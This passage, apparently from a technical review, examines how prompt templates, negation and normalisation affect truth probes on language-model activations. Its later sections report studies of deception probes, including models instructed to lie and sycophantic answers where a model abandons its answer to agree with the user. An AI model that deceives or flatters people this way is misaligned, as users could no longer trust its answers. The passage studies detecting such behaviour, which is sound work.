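Unlike these controls, the instructions helped probes trained on arithmetic transfer to factual tasks. With bare statements at layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations reached a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the three factual tasks, while one trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly. Under the general instructions, the two probes reached 1.0 and 0.96, respectively. The instruction specific to arithmetic helped less. With "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless prefix, probes transferred about as well as they did with bare statements.

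Plausibly, the model computes a verdict at the final token when the text requires one, in a form that is similar for equations and facts. After a bare statement, the final activation has to help predict whatever sentence might come next, and a verdict is less useful for that. This would support the advice to make clear in a template that the last word is a judgement. But in the Gemma models, the gain appeared mainly for probes trained on counting and tested on simple facts, and in all four models, transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor with every template.

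Unlike these templates, a contrast pair continues past "Answer:" to the answer itself, and the probe reads the activation there. Poulis and colleagues did not test that position, but their findings make it likely that the truth direction shifts between templates there too.

### Negation as a choice of wording

A template can use either "This review is positive" or "This review is not negative", which require much the same judgement. Some of the templates written for T0 contain a negation, so it matters whether a truth probe works on statements that contain "not".

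In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann reproduced CCS and a supervised non-linear probe. According to the summary in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), neither probe generalised to negated versions of its data, even when the training data included negated statements.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that truth occupies two dimensions. One direction separates true from false whether or not a sentence is negated. The other separates them too, but its sign flips under negation. One can write this as

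activation ≈ average + τ t_G + τp t_P

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction is t_G, and t_P is the one that depends on polarity, that is, on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. The table gives the values for four statements.

| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
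| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the city is in the country, whether or not the statement contains "not". The polarity-dependent direction may therefore represent only the association between a city and its country, such as "Paris" and "France".

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish the two directions, and will tend to learn their sum. If they are perpendicular, its score on a negated statement (apart from the average) is

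(t_G + t_P) · (τt_G − τt_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

On negated statements, the probe works if t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance if they are equally long, and reverses true and false if t_P is longer.

Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional pattern in models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. It held for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for statements in German. They used the pattern to train a probe that estimates the truth and polarity directions together.

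Later measurements by Poulis and colleagues suggest that the pattern is a stage in the model's processing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the polarity-dependent direction explains about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and the general direction explains about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explains about a third. By layer 16, the general direction explains more than the polarity-dependent direction, whose share is declining.

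As the formula predicts, scores were reversed in the early layers. Probes trained on affirmative facts at layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on new affirmative facts but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. Probes from the middle layers transferred well to negated facts. Poulis and colleagues say that early probes mostly capture sentence polarity, which is slightly misleading. A probe that only detected "not" couldn't separate true affirmative statements from false ones, since none of them contain the word. A probe that detects whether the names in a statement belong together fits both early-layer results.

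Choosing a new sign for each template would hide this failure in an unsupervised probe.

### Is the fault in the probe or in the model?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute that probes fail on negated statements because of the probing methods. They trained four kinds of supervised probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-trained version. The differences between the four kinds of probe mostly disappeared in the stronger models. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that a simple probe is enough to find the representation when it is consistent.

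The trend is believable, but success only required an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level. They also read activations from only one layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions to be equally strong, so a later layer might have given better results. Differences in how far each model's processing had progressed by the chosen layer could explain some of the apparent effect of capability.

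Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, took the other approach and trained new probes on the negated statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, negation did not reduce the AUROC of a non-linear probe trained this way. They conclude that the earlier failure came from the trained probe, not the representations. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite conclusion of Bao and colleagues, because the activations can separate true from false in both forms while using a different direction for each. It is partly a choice of wording whether to attribute the failure to the model for using two directions or to the probe for having learned only one.

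### Polarity-aware CCS

The work on negation described so far mostly uses supervised probes. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) apply a similar test to CCS in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They use harmful or safe claims about social groups rather than true or false factual statements, so their results are only indirectly relevant to truth. They aim to check a probe for consistency, not to make it more accurate.

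Each item has a safe statement and a harmful opposite. Adding "Yes" or "No" to each gives four texts, so one item contains two contrast pairs. The probe's outputs are s_yes and s_no for the safe statement, and h_yes and h_no for the harmful one. A consistent probe should give similar outputs for accepting the safe statement and rejecting the harmful one, so s_yes should be close to h_no, and s_no to h_yes.

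The measure called Polar Consistency is half the sum of the squares of these two gaps:

PC = ± ½[(s_yes − h_no)² + (s_no − h_yes)²]

Despite the name, a value near zero is good. The sign is positive if the probe prefers the same statement under both endings, meaning that s_yes − h_yes and h_no − s_no have the same sign, and negative if they have opposite signs. The Contradiction Index measures whether the probe accepts both statements or rejects both, and should also be low:

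CI = s_yes h_yes + s_no h_no

The first four rows of the table are illustrative cases from the paper, and the last is a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything.

| Case | s_yes | s_no | h_yes | h_no | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Prefers the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Preference depends on the ending | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
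| No clear preference | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The measures should be interpreted alongside accuracy. A probe that rates harmful statements above safe ones scores as well as one that does the reverse, which is the same sign problem as in CCS. A probe that doesn't clearly rate either kind higher can have the lowest Contradiction Index, and one that has learned nothing gets a perfect Polar Consistency score.

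Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters on three datasets. The first has 622 pairs that mix negation with freer rephrasing. The second has 625 pairs that differ only by "not". The third is a control that replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so the two halves of a pair no longer contradict each other.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the mixed pairs and the "not" pairs had similar scores on both measures, with mean differences of 0.03 for Polar Consistency and 0.07 for the Contradiction Index. The differences between the "not" and "ttt" versions were 0.27 and 0.32. A probe that only detected the word "not" could not have produced these results, because "not" occurs in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so its presence barely helps to distinguish them.

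This is decent evidence that an unsupervised probe can capture what a negation means, at least in some layers. The comparison excludes results with an accuracy below 62.5%. On the two main datasets, only about half the layers of the larger models and 19% of those in the smaller models reached that threshold. Among larger models, the layers with at least 75% accuracy had a median Contradiction Index of 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of a probe that has learned nothing. So even accurate probes often gave uncertain or inconsistent outputs for individual items.

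### Wording unlike ordinary text

A template can also weaken the truth signal by making a text unusual. Haller and colleagues studied this by altering the statements themselves with typos, stray punctuation, Yoda-style inverted word order, and machine translation into French and Spanish. They tested ten models on four datasets of facts or questions with answers, and retrained the probes on each altered version. A drop in AUROC therefore means the activations separate true from false less well, not just that an old probe no longer fits.

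To compare the alterations, they measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the tokens of a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

For Llama 3.1 8B, all the methods started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, and AUROC fell steadily as perplexity rose. It also fell on the other datasets, to varying degrees. Missing knowledge alone does not explain the drop, because it also occurred on questions that the model normally answers correctly.

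Larger models did not have more robust truth signals. The signal was least robust in Llama 3.1 70B and most robust in Gemma-3 4B, at least for the non-linear probe. This seems to conflict with Bao and colleagues' finding that more capable models represent truth more consistently, though that finding concerns consistency under negation rather than resistance to typos. The exact slopes deserve little weight because Haller and colleagues report −1.76 for one combination of model, probe and dataset in one analysis and −0.53 in another that appears to use the same combination.

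Translation was an exception to the overall pattern. It reduced AUROC more than its small increase in perplexity would predict. Errors in the machine translation could explain some of the extra drop, because a mistranslated statement may no longer match its truth label.

It is uncertain how far Haller and colleagues' results apply to templates. A typo in a name can remove information needed to judge a claim, which a template does not do. They did not test natural paraphrases, because it is hard to generate many that are unusual but keep the meaning. Their results are a reason to be wary of contorted templates, but they don't show that two normal phrasings have different effects.

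### Sentences before the claim

Most templates put something in front of the claim, such as an instruction or a solved example. Schouten and colleagues measured how a preceding sentence affects the probe's output. One of their templates starts with a description of a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water". It then labels a second claim, "The children are wet", with one of the contrast pair's two label words, "correct" or "incorrect".

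One study compared the probe's output for a claim on its own with its output when the claim followed a relevant premise, an unrelated premise or a premise made of random characters. It used 7- and 13-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families. The probes included supervised probes, CCS and a new method related to CCS that converges more reliably.

Relevant premises mostly moved the probes' outputs in the right direction. For Llama-2-7B and school science questions, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave claims presented alone an average probability of 0.50 of being true. This average rose to 0.78 after supporting premises and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones.

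However, premises that should have made no difference also shifted the output. For the same probe, unrelated premises changed the probability of a claim 0.90 times as much as relevant ones did, and random characters changed it 1.04 times as much. Probes trained on texts with premises had lower ratios, 0.58 and 0.52, but these are still large for text with no bearing on the claim. The larger Llama model was not consistently better.

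Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B five solved examples before each multiple-choice question. When three of the examples were wrong, the probes did almost as well as when all five were correct, and generally better than with no examples.

The studies probably got different results because they measured different things. If a prefix raises every score by the same amount, the order of the items and the AUROC stay the same, but each probability changes and many items can cross the 0.5 threshold. Normalising on the new template would remove this shift.

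### Evidence for shared directions

Some probes transfer across very different formats, so differences between templates don't rule out a common truth direction. Bao and colleagues trained probes on short statements, such as ones about cities, and applied them to questions paired with answers. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, these probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. On trivia questions, 55% of the model's sampled answers were correct, and keeping only those that a probe classified as true raised this to 64%. This gain is useful, but the probe accepted 80% of all answers, including many wrong ones.

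Ying and colleagues suggest that a model has truth directions of varying generality, from ones that work almost everywhere to ones that work for only one kind of statement. This could explain both the successes and the failures. They trained supervised probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

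One of the datasets on which these probes failed is close to a change of template, because it puts the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before ordinary true and false statements. Since the user now expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues count the true statements as the lies. The ordinary probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 under this labeling. Scoring them against literal truth would give about 0.45, which is equally close to chance, so with the instruction in front, the usual direction tracked neither what was true nor what the user expected.

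The probes also failed on sycophantic answers, where a model drops its original answer to agree with the user. They transferred better in the base version of Llama 70B (0.74) than in the chat version (0.62), so chat training seems to have moved this kind of falsehood further from other kinds.

Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. So a probe's failure to transfer from one wording to another does not rule out a common direction. But the joint probe's success is limited evidence for a general representation of truth, because a joint probe can succeed without one. Suppose truth shifts the activations by ±a under one template and by ±b under another, with a and b perpendicular. A probe with the direction a + b separates true from false under both templates, even though the model has no common truth direction.

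Ying and colleagues say such a mixture could explain one of their results. Adding the general direction to Llama 8B's activations made the model slightly worse at favouring correct answers over incorrect ones, while adding most of the specific directions made it slightly better. The effects were small, and the test used factual questions, which suit the specific directions.

They also removed the direction found by the joint probe and trained again, repeating this several times. The first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, each classified every kind of statement well. So two probes from different templates can be perpendicular even if the same set of directions works for both templates. Roger's twenty perpendicular CCS probes are further evidence for this.

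### When a probe fails on a new template

The most informative next step is to train a supervised probe on the new template, using the same examples, and compare it with the old probe. This needs labels, but a few hundred are often enough for a rough answer on an easy task.

| Old probe on the new template | New supervised probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High AUROC, low accuracy | Good | All scores have shifted, and the threshold no longer fits |
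| AUROC near 0 | Good | The old probe follows something whose link to truth has reversed, as with negation, or the labels are reversed |
| AUROC near 0.5 | Good | Truth is still readable, but along another direction |
| AUROC near 0.5 | Poor | The chosen layer and token do not hold truth in linear form |

If the old probe was unsupervised, one can also retrain it on the new template and compare its accuracy with this supervised ceiling. A large gap suggests that the retrained probe has picked up a distractor instead of truth.

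Both probes can perform poorly even when the model has the knowledge. The information may appear at a later layer, since instructions can delay it, or at a different token. The model may also never have computed the answer because the wording did not require it. Trying several layers takes little compute and rules out the later-layer explanation.

The result is harder to interpret when the new probe works and the old one doesn't. The model may represent truth in two ways, or it may represent truth in one way and the old probe may have combined it with a property that correlated with truth under the old template, such as the association between a city and its country. If the two properties always agree in the training data, the labels can't distinguish these cases. That requires examples where the properties differ, such as negated statements, which are false when they pair a city with its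 own country.

A probe that works under both templates may still detect a different feature under each. After "Is the following correct? … Answer:", the final activation might contain a judgement about the statement or the answer the model is about to give. These match when the model represents the facts correctly and answers honestly. They differ when it outputs something it represents as false, which is the case truth probes are meant for.

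## How to make a probe depend less on its template

The easiest remedy is to change how the data is normalised. When a dataset uses several templates, one can compute the averages to subtract either over all the texts or separately for each template. This choice can determine whether the probe detects truth or only the template.

### Normalising each template separately

Here is an invented example with two templates, A and B. Each number is the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair (x+ minus x-) along one direction in the activations.

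| Template | x+ is | Difference | Minus the pooled mean | Minus the template's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| A | False | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| B | True | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| B | False | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Subtracting the pooled mean of 4 leaves positive numbers for template A and negative numbers for template B. A probe that splits the pairs at zero therefore sorts them by template and classifies truth correctly half the time. Subtracting each template's own mean instead, 6 for A and 2 for B, leaves +1 when x+ is true and −1 when it is false.

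The pooled mean fails because changing the label word has a larger effect under A than under B. This can easily happen, for instance if A ends in "positive" or "negative" and B in "yes" or "no". Subtracting the pooled mean leaves a combination of template and label word, the same kind that made probes on Chinchilla sort film reviews by "Banana" and "Shed". In the example, this combination contributes a variance of 4 and truth contributes 1, and unsupervised probes favour high variance.

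Burns and colleagues normalise each template separately by default, so the low spread they report across templates already includes the benefit of doing so. Their main tables don't include results with averages pooled across templates, so they don't show how large that benefit is.

The method fails if the share of true x+ texts differs between templates. For example, if every x+ under A is true and every x+ under B is false, the differences are 7 and 7 under A and 1 and 1 under B, and subtracting each template's mean leaves only zeros. Writing every example in every template or assigning examples to templates at random prevents this.

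Subtracting a mean only shifts the activations, so if truth lies along different directions under templates A and B, those directions will still differ afterwards. Poulis and colleagues used supervised probes and found such a difference between bare statements and statements with an instruction.

### Training on several templates at once

Burns and colleagues also train one probe on all of a dataset's templates by default. The idea is that truth is present under every template, while many distractor features are present under only some.

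A simple model shows when this works. Suppose that truth contributes a variance of t² under every template. Each template also has a distractor of its own, which contributes a variance of v along a direction that is inactive under the other templates. If one pools k templates in equal numbers, the variance along the truth direction is still t², but the variance along each distractor's direction is only v/k. A probe that follows the largest variance then finds truth if

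t² > v/k

If a distractor has four times the variance of truth, a probe trained on one template will detect the distractor. Using nine templates reduces the distractor's variance to 0.44 times that of truth, so the probe will detect truth instead.

However, Burns and colleagues did not compare pooled training with training on an ordinary single template. Farquhar and colleagues did, in an appendix to their work on distractors, and found no systematic benefit:

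- On BoolQ, a single template was slightly worse than several for Chinchilla and T5, and about equally good for T5-FLAN-XXL.
- On IMDB with Chinchilla, a single template was slightly better, and accuracy varied less between random starting points.
- On DBpedia with T5, a single template was also slightly better.
- The other combinations of model and dataset showed little difference.

This is consistent with the low spread that Burns and colleagues report, because accuracy and spread are different quantities. For example, a probe trained on one template might be right 85% of the time on that template and 70% of the time on others, while a pooled probe is right 80% of the time on all of them. The pooled probe depends less on wording, but the first looks better when tested only on its own template.

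In the simple model, pooling can help only when a distractor is stronger than truth under a single template. Unsupervised probes on Chinchilla already predicted sentiment well with the ordinary IMDB template, so pooling had little to correct.

The templates may also have been too similar to add much. Poulis and colleagues found that supervised probes trained under differently worded instructions have highly similar directions. If nine templates are rewordings of one instruction, a distractor that appears under one will probably appear under the others, so its variance will not shrink to v/9.

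This suggests mixing templates of different kinds, such as questions and plain statements. But if the truth direction differs between the kinds, mixing them can spread the variance due to truth over more than one direction. Suppose half the texts have truth along a direction a, and the other half along a perpendicular direction b. In the pooled data, the variance due to truth is only t²/2 along a, b, or any direction between them. A distractor common to all the texts keeps its full variance v, so it now has the largest variance if v is more than t²/2, rather than t².

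The principal-component method also doesn't favor the direction halfway between a and b, the one that works equally well on both kinds of text. It could just as easily return a, which carries no information about truth in half the texts. The CCS loss pushes somewhat toward the halfway direction, because it penalizes every pair that gets probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5.

### Penalising disagreement between paraphrases

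Pooled training trains a probe on different wordings of a question without identifying them as paraphrases. In spring 2023, a team from EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group) and elsewhere began working on a method that uses the link between paraphrases. A claim and its paraphrase have the same truth value, so a truth probe should give them about the same score.

The VINC method (variance, invariance and negative covariance) extends the principal-component method. It computes that method's confidence and consistency terms from averages over paraphrases and adds a penalty for disagreement between the paraphrases.

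Suppose there are n questions, each written in k ways. Let m+ be the average activation of the k versions of x+ for a question, and m- the same for x-. VINC builds three matrices:

V = Cov(m+) + Cov(m-)

N = −Cov(m+, m-) − Cov(m-, m+)

I = −(average over questions of Cov(x+) + Cov(x-) among the paraphrases of one question)

V, the variance term, favours directions that give the questions very different scores. N, the negative covariance term, favours directions that give the two halves of a pair opposite scores. I, the invariance term, is never positive, and it is zero along directions that give all paraphrases of a question the same score.

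The probe's direction w is the vector of length one that maximises

wᵀAw, with A = αV + βI + γN

where the weights α, β and γ are zero or more. With one paraphrase per question and α = γ = 1, this is the principal-component method again.

The maximum has an exact solution. To keep the length of w at one, add a Lagrange multiplier λ and set the derivative with respect to w to zero:

L = wᵀAw − λ(wᵀw − 1)

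2Aw − 2λw = 0, so Aw = λw

So w must be an eigenvector of A, a vector that A only scales. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ gives wᵀAw = λ, so the best w is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. "Largest" means most positive, because the invariance term can make some eigenvalues strongly negative. Unlike CCS, the method does not depend on a random starting point. It does not determine the sign of w, so EleutherAI uses labelled examples to choose it.

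The next table shows the effect of the terms in an invented case with three paraphrases per question and all weights equal to one. Along each direction, x- always gets the opposite score of x+.

| Direction | Score of x+ | V | N | I | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +1 or −1, the same for all three paraphrases | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| A feature that changes with the wording | +3 or −3, at random for each paraphrase | 6 | 6 | −12 | 0 |
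| A wrong feature that all wordings share | +2 or −2, the same for all three paraphrases | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |

Averaging over paraphrases reduces the variance of the feature that changes with the wording from 9 to 3 in each half, but without the invariance term this feature still scores 12, compared with 4 for truth. Adding the term lowers its score to 0 and leaves truth at 4. The wrong feature that all wordings share scores highest with or without the term.

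VINC-S adds some supervision by using labelled examples. It computes the average activation of true texts and of false texts, and adds a fourth matrix that favours directions along which the two averages are far apart. With this term alone, the solution is the direction of the line between the two averages, a simple supervised probe known as difference-in-means.

EleutherAI also uses LEACE to erase linear information about which half of the pair a text belongs to and which paraphrase it uses. LEACE edits activations so that a linear probe can no longer recover a given label. Erasing the two labels one at a time may not be enough, because information about their combination can remain, as in the example with templates A and B. Treating each combination of half and paraphrase as a separate label avoids this.

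### What VINC-S achieved

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on 12 tasks with models trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". It trained the probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts, then tested whether they could tell true from false on harder questions in Bob's contexts.

With one way of producing the paraphrases, which puts the same outer template around all of them, the average AUROC over all layers was:

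| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference-in-means (supervised) | 0.630 |
| Principal-component method | 0.611 |

All three figures are low, and the gain from VINC-S is small. EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. The best settings were all those that included the variance term and left out negative covariance. These settings gave the invariance term different weights, so that term apparently made little difference among them. EleutherAI concludes that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful".

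When the probes used only the earliest layer that already held most of the information, nearly all settings worked about equally well if they included the variance term. The team had expected that term to be useless because it has no basis in logic. This result fits the finding that the confidence loss accounts for most of CCS's performance.

The evidence on negative covariance is mixed. EleutherAI found it harmful when looking at all layers. But in 2025 Schouten and Bloem proposed a method that amounts to using this term alone, without paraphrases, and it worked well on Llama-2-7b. It reached 93% accuracy on Amazon reviews, compared with 53% for the principal-component method, when reading the full stop after the answer. The two tests are very different, though, because Schouten and Bloem trained and tested on the same kind of text at one layer, while EleutherAI tested transfer to contexts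 where the models had learned to give wrong answers.

EleutherAI's results provide little evidence about whether the invariance term reduces template sensitivity, because the team measured transfer from Alice to Bob and not the spread across wordings. For every method, they also always averaged the probe's scores over all paraphrases before computing AUROC, which already cancels much of the disagreement that the term penalises. A fairer test would score each paraphrase separately.

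The activations were also somewhat unusual because they were taken at the answer, whereas the training that taught the models to make errors concerned the token before it. EleutherAI thinks the idea is worth trying again on more capable models, which may represent paraphrases more consistently.

### Cluster normalisation

Normalising each template separately requires knowing which template each text uses. The same approach would remove the effect of "Banana" and "Shed" if one knew that the texts contained these words, but a researcher often doesn't know what the distractor is. The cluster normalisation of Laurito and colleagues tries to find the groups automatically:

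1. Run both halves of each pair through the model and take the activation at the last token.
2. Average the two activations of each pair. The label word and truth differ between the halves, so their effects should mostly cancel. An inserted word is the same in both halves, so its effect remains.
3. Cluster these averages. Laurito and colleagues use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and doesn't need to know how many there are. They set the smallest allowed cluster to five pairs.
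4. Within each cluster, subtract the average of the x+ activations from each x+ and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for x-.
5. Train CCS or the principal-component method on the result.

The method uses the clusters only for training and applies ordinary normalisation to the test set, because new data may not fit any of the clusters.

The main tests use Mistral-7B and IMDB reviews to repeat the experiments with the inserted word and with Alice's stated opinion. The table gives accuracy on the review's sentiment.

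| Method | Inserted word, ordinary normalisation | Inserted word, cluster normalisation | Alice's opinion, ordinary normalisation | Alice's opinion, cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| Principal-component method | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |

With the inserted word, both methods improve a lot but remain well below the supervised ceiling of 94%. With Alice's opinion, CCS improves as much, but the principal-component method hardly changes. The supervised ceiling there is 85%.

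Laurito and colleagues repeated both tests on five other models with at most 8 billion parameters. Cluster normalisation usually helped, though less in the test with Alice's opinion than in the one with the inserted word. The exception was Phi-2, where it made the probes worse in the opinion test. Laurito and colleagues suggest this may be because Phi-2 is less capable.

Laurito and colleagues could not test the method on the opinion that the prompt only implies, Alice's refusal to say "company". On Mistral-7B, no CCS probe followed Alice's opinion, even with ordinary normalisation, so there was no such error for the method to correct. The model's own answers did change, with accuracy on companies falling from 96% to 39%. The researchers think the probes were unaffected because Mistral-7B is much smaller than Chinchilla and represents Alice's bias less clearly.

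### Where cluster normalisation fails

Laurito and colleagues also found that their method does not make a probe less sensitive to ordinary changes of template. They tested it on CommonClaim, a dataset of statements that includes many common misconceptions, using the three templates from the TruthfulQA experiment (the default, the literal instruction and Professor Smith). The table gives accuracies for Mistral-7B.

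| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 65% | 74% | 76% |
| Principal-component method | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Principal-component method with cluster normalisation | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Supervised ceiling | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Their explanation is that the template changes the quality of the knowledge itself, for instance by making the model simulate a careful expert, and that there is no distractor to remove here.

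However, a probe trained with labels detects truth equally well with every template. This suggests that the default template leaves truth readable but less prominent, so unsupervised probes tend to miss it. The earlier results on Chinchilla could not settle this.

Laurito and colleagues could not draw any conclusion from their results on TruthfulQA itself because accuracy varied too much between runs. They also consider many of its questions ambiguous.

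Cluster normalisation also works only on distractors that divide the texts into separate groups. Text length, for example, varies gradually and may produce no clusters. The method leaves in place any combination of a distractor with truth itself, though it can remove a combination with the label word.

The greatest risk is that the clusters coincide with the classes. Both halves of a pair contain the same review, so their average may well reflect whether the review is positive. If one cluster contained only positive reviews, every x+ in it that ends in "positive" would be true, and subtracting the cluster's average would remove truth along with the label word. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the averages contain no such information, and say this seems to hold in practice but needs more study.

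Small clusters can cause the same problem by chance. In a cluster of five pairs from a balanced dataset, the probability that all five x+ texts are true or all five are false is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%.

Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on some of their 2026 datasets, which have more realistic distractors. They judged that this did not meaningfully change their conclusion that no method handles such distractors reliably. When the groups are known, as with templates, normalising by template is safer than having an algorithm guess the groups.

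### Averaging predictions over templates

Another option is to train a separate probe for each template, write each new question in all the templates, and average the probes' scores. A mistake that occurs under only one wording then has little effect on the average.

How much this helps depends on how similar the probes' errors are. Suppose that the error in each probe's score has variance s² and that the errors of any two probes have correlation ρ. The error of the average over k probes then has variance

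s² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If the errors of nine probes are uncorrelated, the variance falls to 11% of s². If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 64%, and adding more templates cannot bring it below 60%. In practice, errors on the same question are usually correlated.

Unsupervised probes cancel each other out when averaged unless their signs match. Matching the signs doesn't require labels. Canavan and colleagues add probes to an ensemble one at a time and flip any probe that agrees with the current ensemble on fewer than half of the training examples. They also tried scaling all the probes to the same variance, which did not help. But their ensembles combine many probes trained on one template, so their results don't measure the benefit of averaging over templates.

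The closest evidence comes from EleutherAI, which took the difference between the two halves of each pair and then averaged one probe's scores over paraphrases. EleutherAI reports that the two steps together have a large effect on performance but gives no separate figures for each.

Averaging increases the computation needed to use a probe. With nine templates and two halves per pair, the model has to process 18 texts to answer one question. Pooled training avoids this extra computation because the finished probe can work with a single template.

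### Adding varied styles to the training data

Pooled training can also vary the style of the whole text. The best recent evidence comes from supervised probes for deception, so it bears only indirectly on unsupervised truth probes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) used Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 factual questions under two system messages, one for honest answers and one for false answers. The probes learned to distinguish the two conditions from the activation at the end of the response.

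On ordinary text, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, slightly worse than chance, for the 27-billion-parameter model.

Kumar then added four styles to the training data (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) and tested the new probes on the other four. The table compares these probes with ones trained only on ordinary text.

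| Held-out style | 4B, ordinary training | 4B, varied training | 27B, ordinary training | 27B, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Varied training clearly helps the probe with styles it has not seen, most of all sarcastic and Shakespearean answers. The average gain is about 0.06 for both models.

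Varied training explains only part of the difference between the earlier 0.485 and 0.983. In the second experiment, the probes on the 27-billion-parameter model read layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 even ordinary training reaches 0.921. Kumar notes the change of layer but still attributes the larger model's collapse entirely to narrow training data. The figures suggest that the choice of layer mattered more than the training data. The smaller model's results also differ between the two experiments (0.542 and 0.993 for the robotic style with ordinary training), although Kumar describes a change of layer only for the larger model.

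The improved probes also may not detect deception. Between 29% and 41% of the answers in the deceptive condition may not have been deceptive, because the model answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The original probes scored these answers just like actual lies. Kumar concludes that the probes detect whether the model is under a deceptive instruction, and that varied training may only have made them better at this. All eight styles share that instruction, so varying the style cannot separate the instruction's effect from deception.

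### A wrong feature that all the templates share

Remedies that rely on agreement between templates can remove features that change with the wording, but they cannot remove a wrong feature that is equally strong under all the templates, as in the VINC example.

Schouten and Bloem found a real case in COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. The strongest direction their method found in Llama-2-7b predicted the right answer with only 53% accuracy. They looked at the examples with the most extreme scores to find out what the direction represented.

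One of these begins "The host served dinner to his guests" and asks whether the effect was that the guests went hungry or that they were gracious. The unpleasant effect scored 3.2 and the pleasant one −2.3. Other examples followed the same pattern, so the direction seems to represent whether an answer describes something good or bad. The second-strongest direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs.

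Rewording the question would probably not have removed this feature, because it comes from the candidate answers, which stay the same under every template. One can remove it by changing the data, for instance by keeping only questions whose two answers are about equally pleasant. This requires having noticed the feature, but not knowing which answer is right.

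## How to check that a result does not rest on one template

Every published accuracy for a truth probe was measured with particular templates. To judge it, a reader needs to know what the accuracy would have been with other reasonable wordings, and what score a probe could have reached without detecting truth.

### Choosing the templates

Researchers should fix their templates before training any probe and publish the whole list. If they choose afterwards, a template on which the probe failed will look badly written, and they will be tempted to drop it. Some templates really are badly written, but researchers can identify those by reading them.

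It helps to start from a reference template and change one feature at a time, so that a change in accuracy has only one likely cause. For film reviews, the set might begin like this:

| Feature changed | Text after the review | Label words |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | What is the sentiment of this review, positive or negative? | positive, negative |
| Label words | What is the sentiment of this review, good or bad? | good, bad |
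| Option order | What is the sentiment of this review, negative or positive? | positive, negative |
| Question form | Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this review is | positive, negative |
| Punctuation | What is the sentiment of this review: positive or negative? | positive, negative |

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) requires prompt variants of one test to share certain features, including the task, the inserted content, the answer format and the scoring method. New label words only loosely meet the answer-format condition, and adding "not" to a template reverses the correct label word, so it is sensible to report the effect of each separately.

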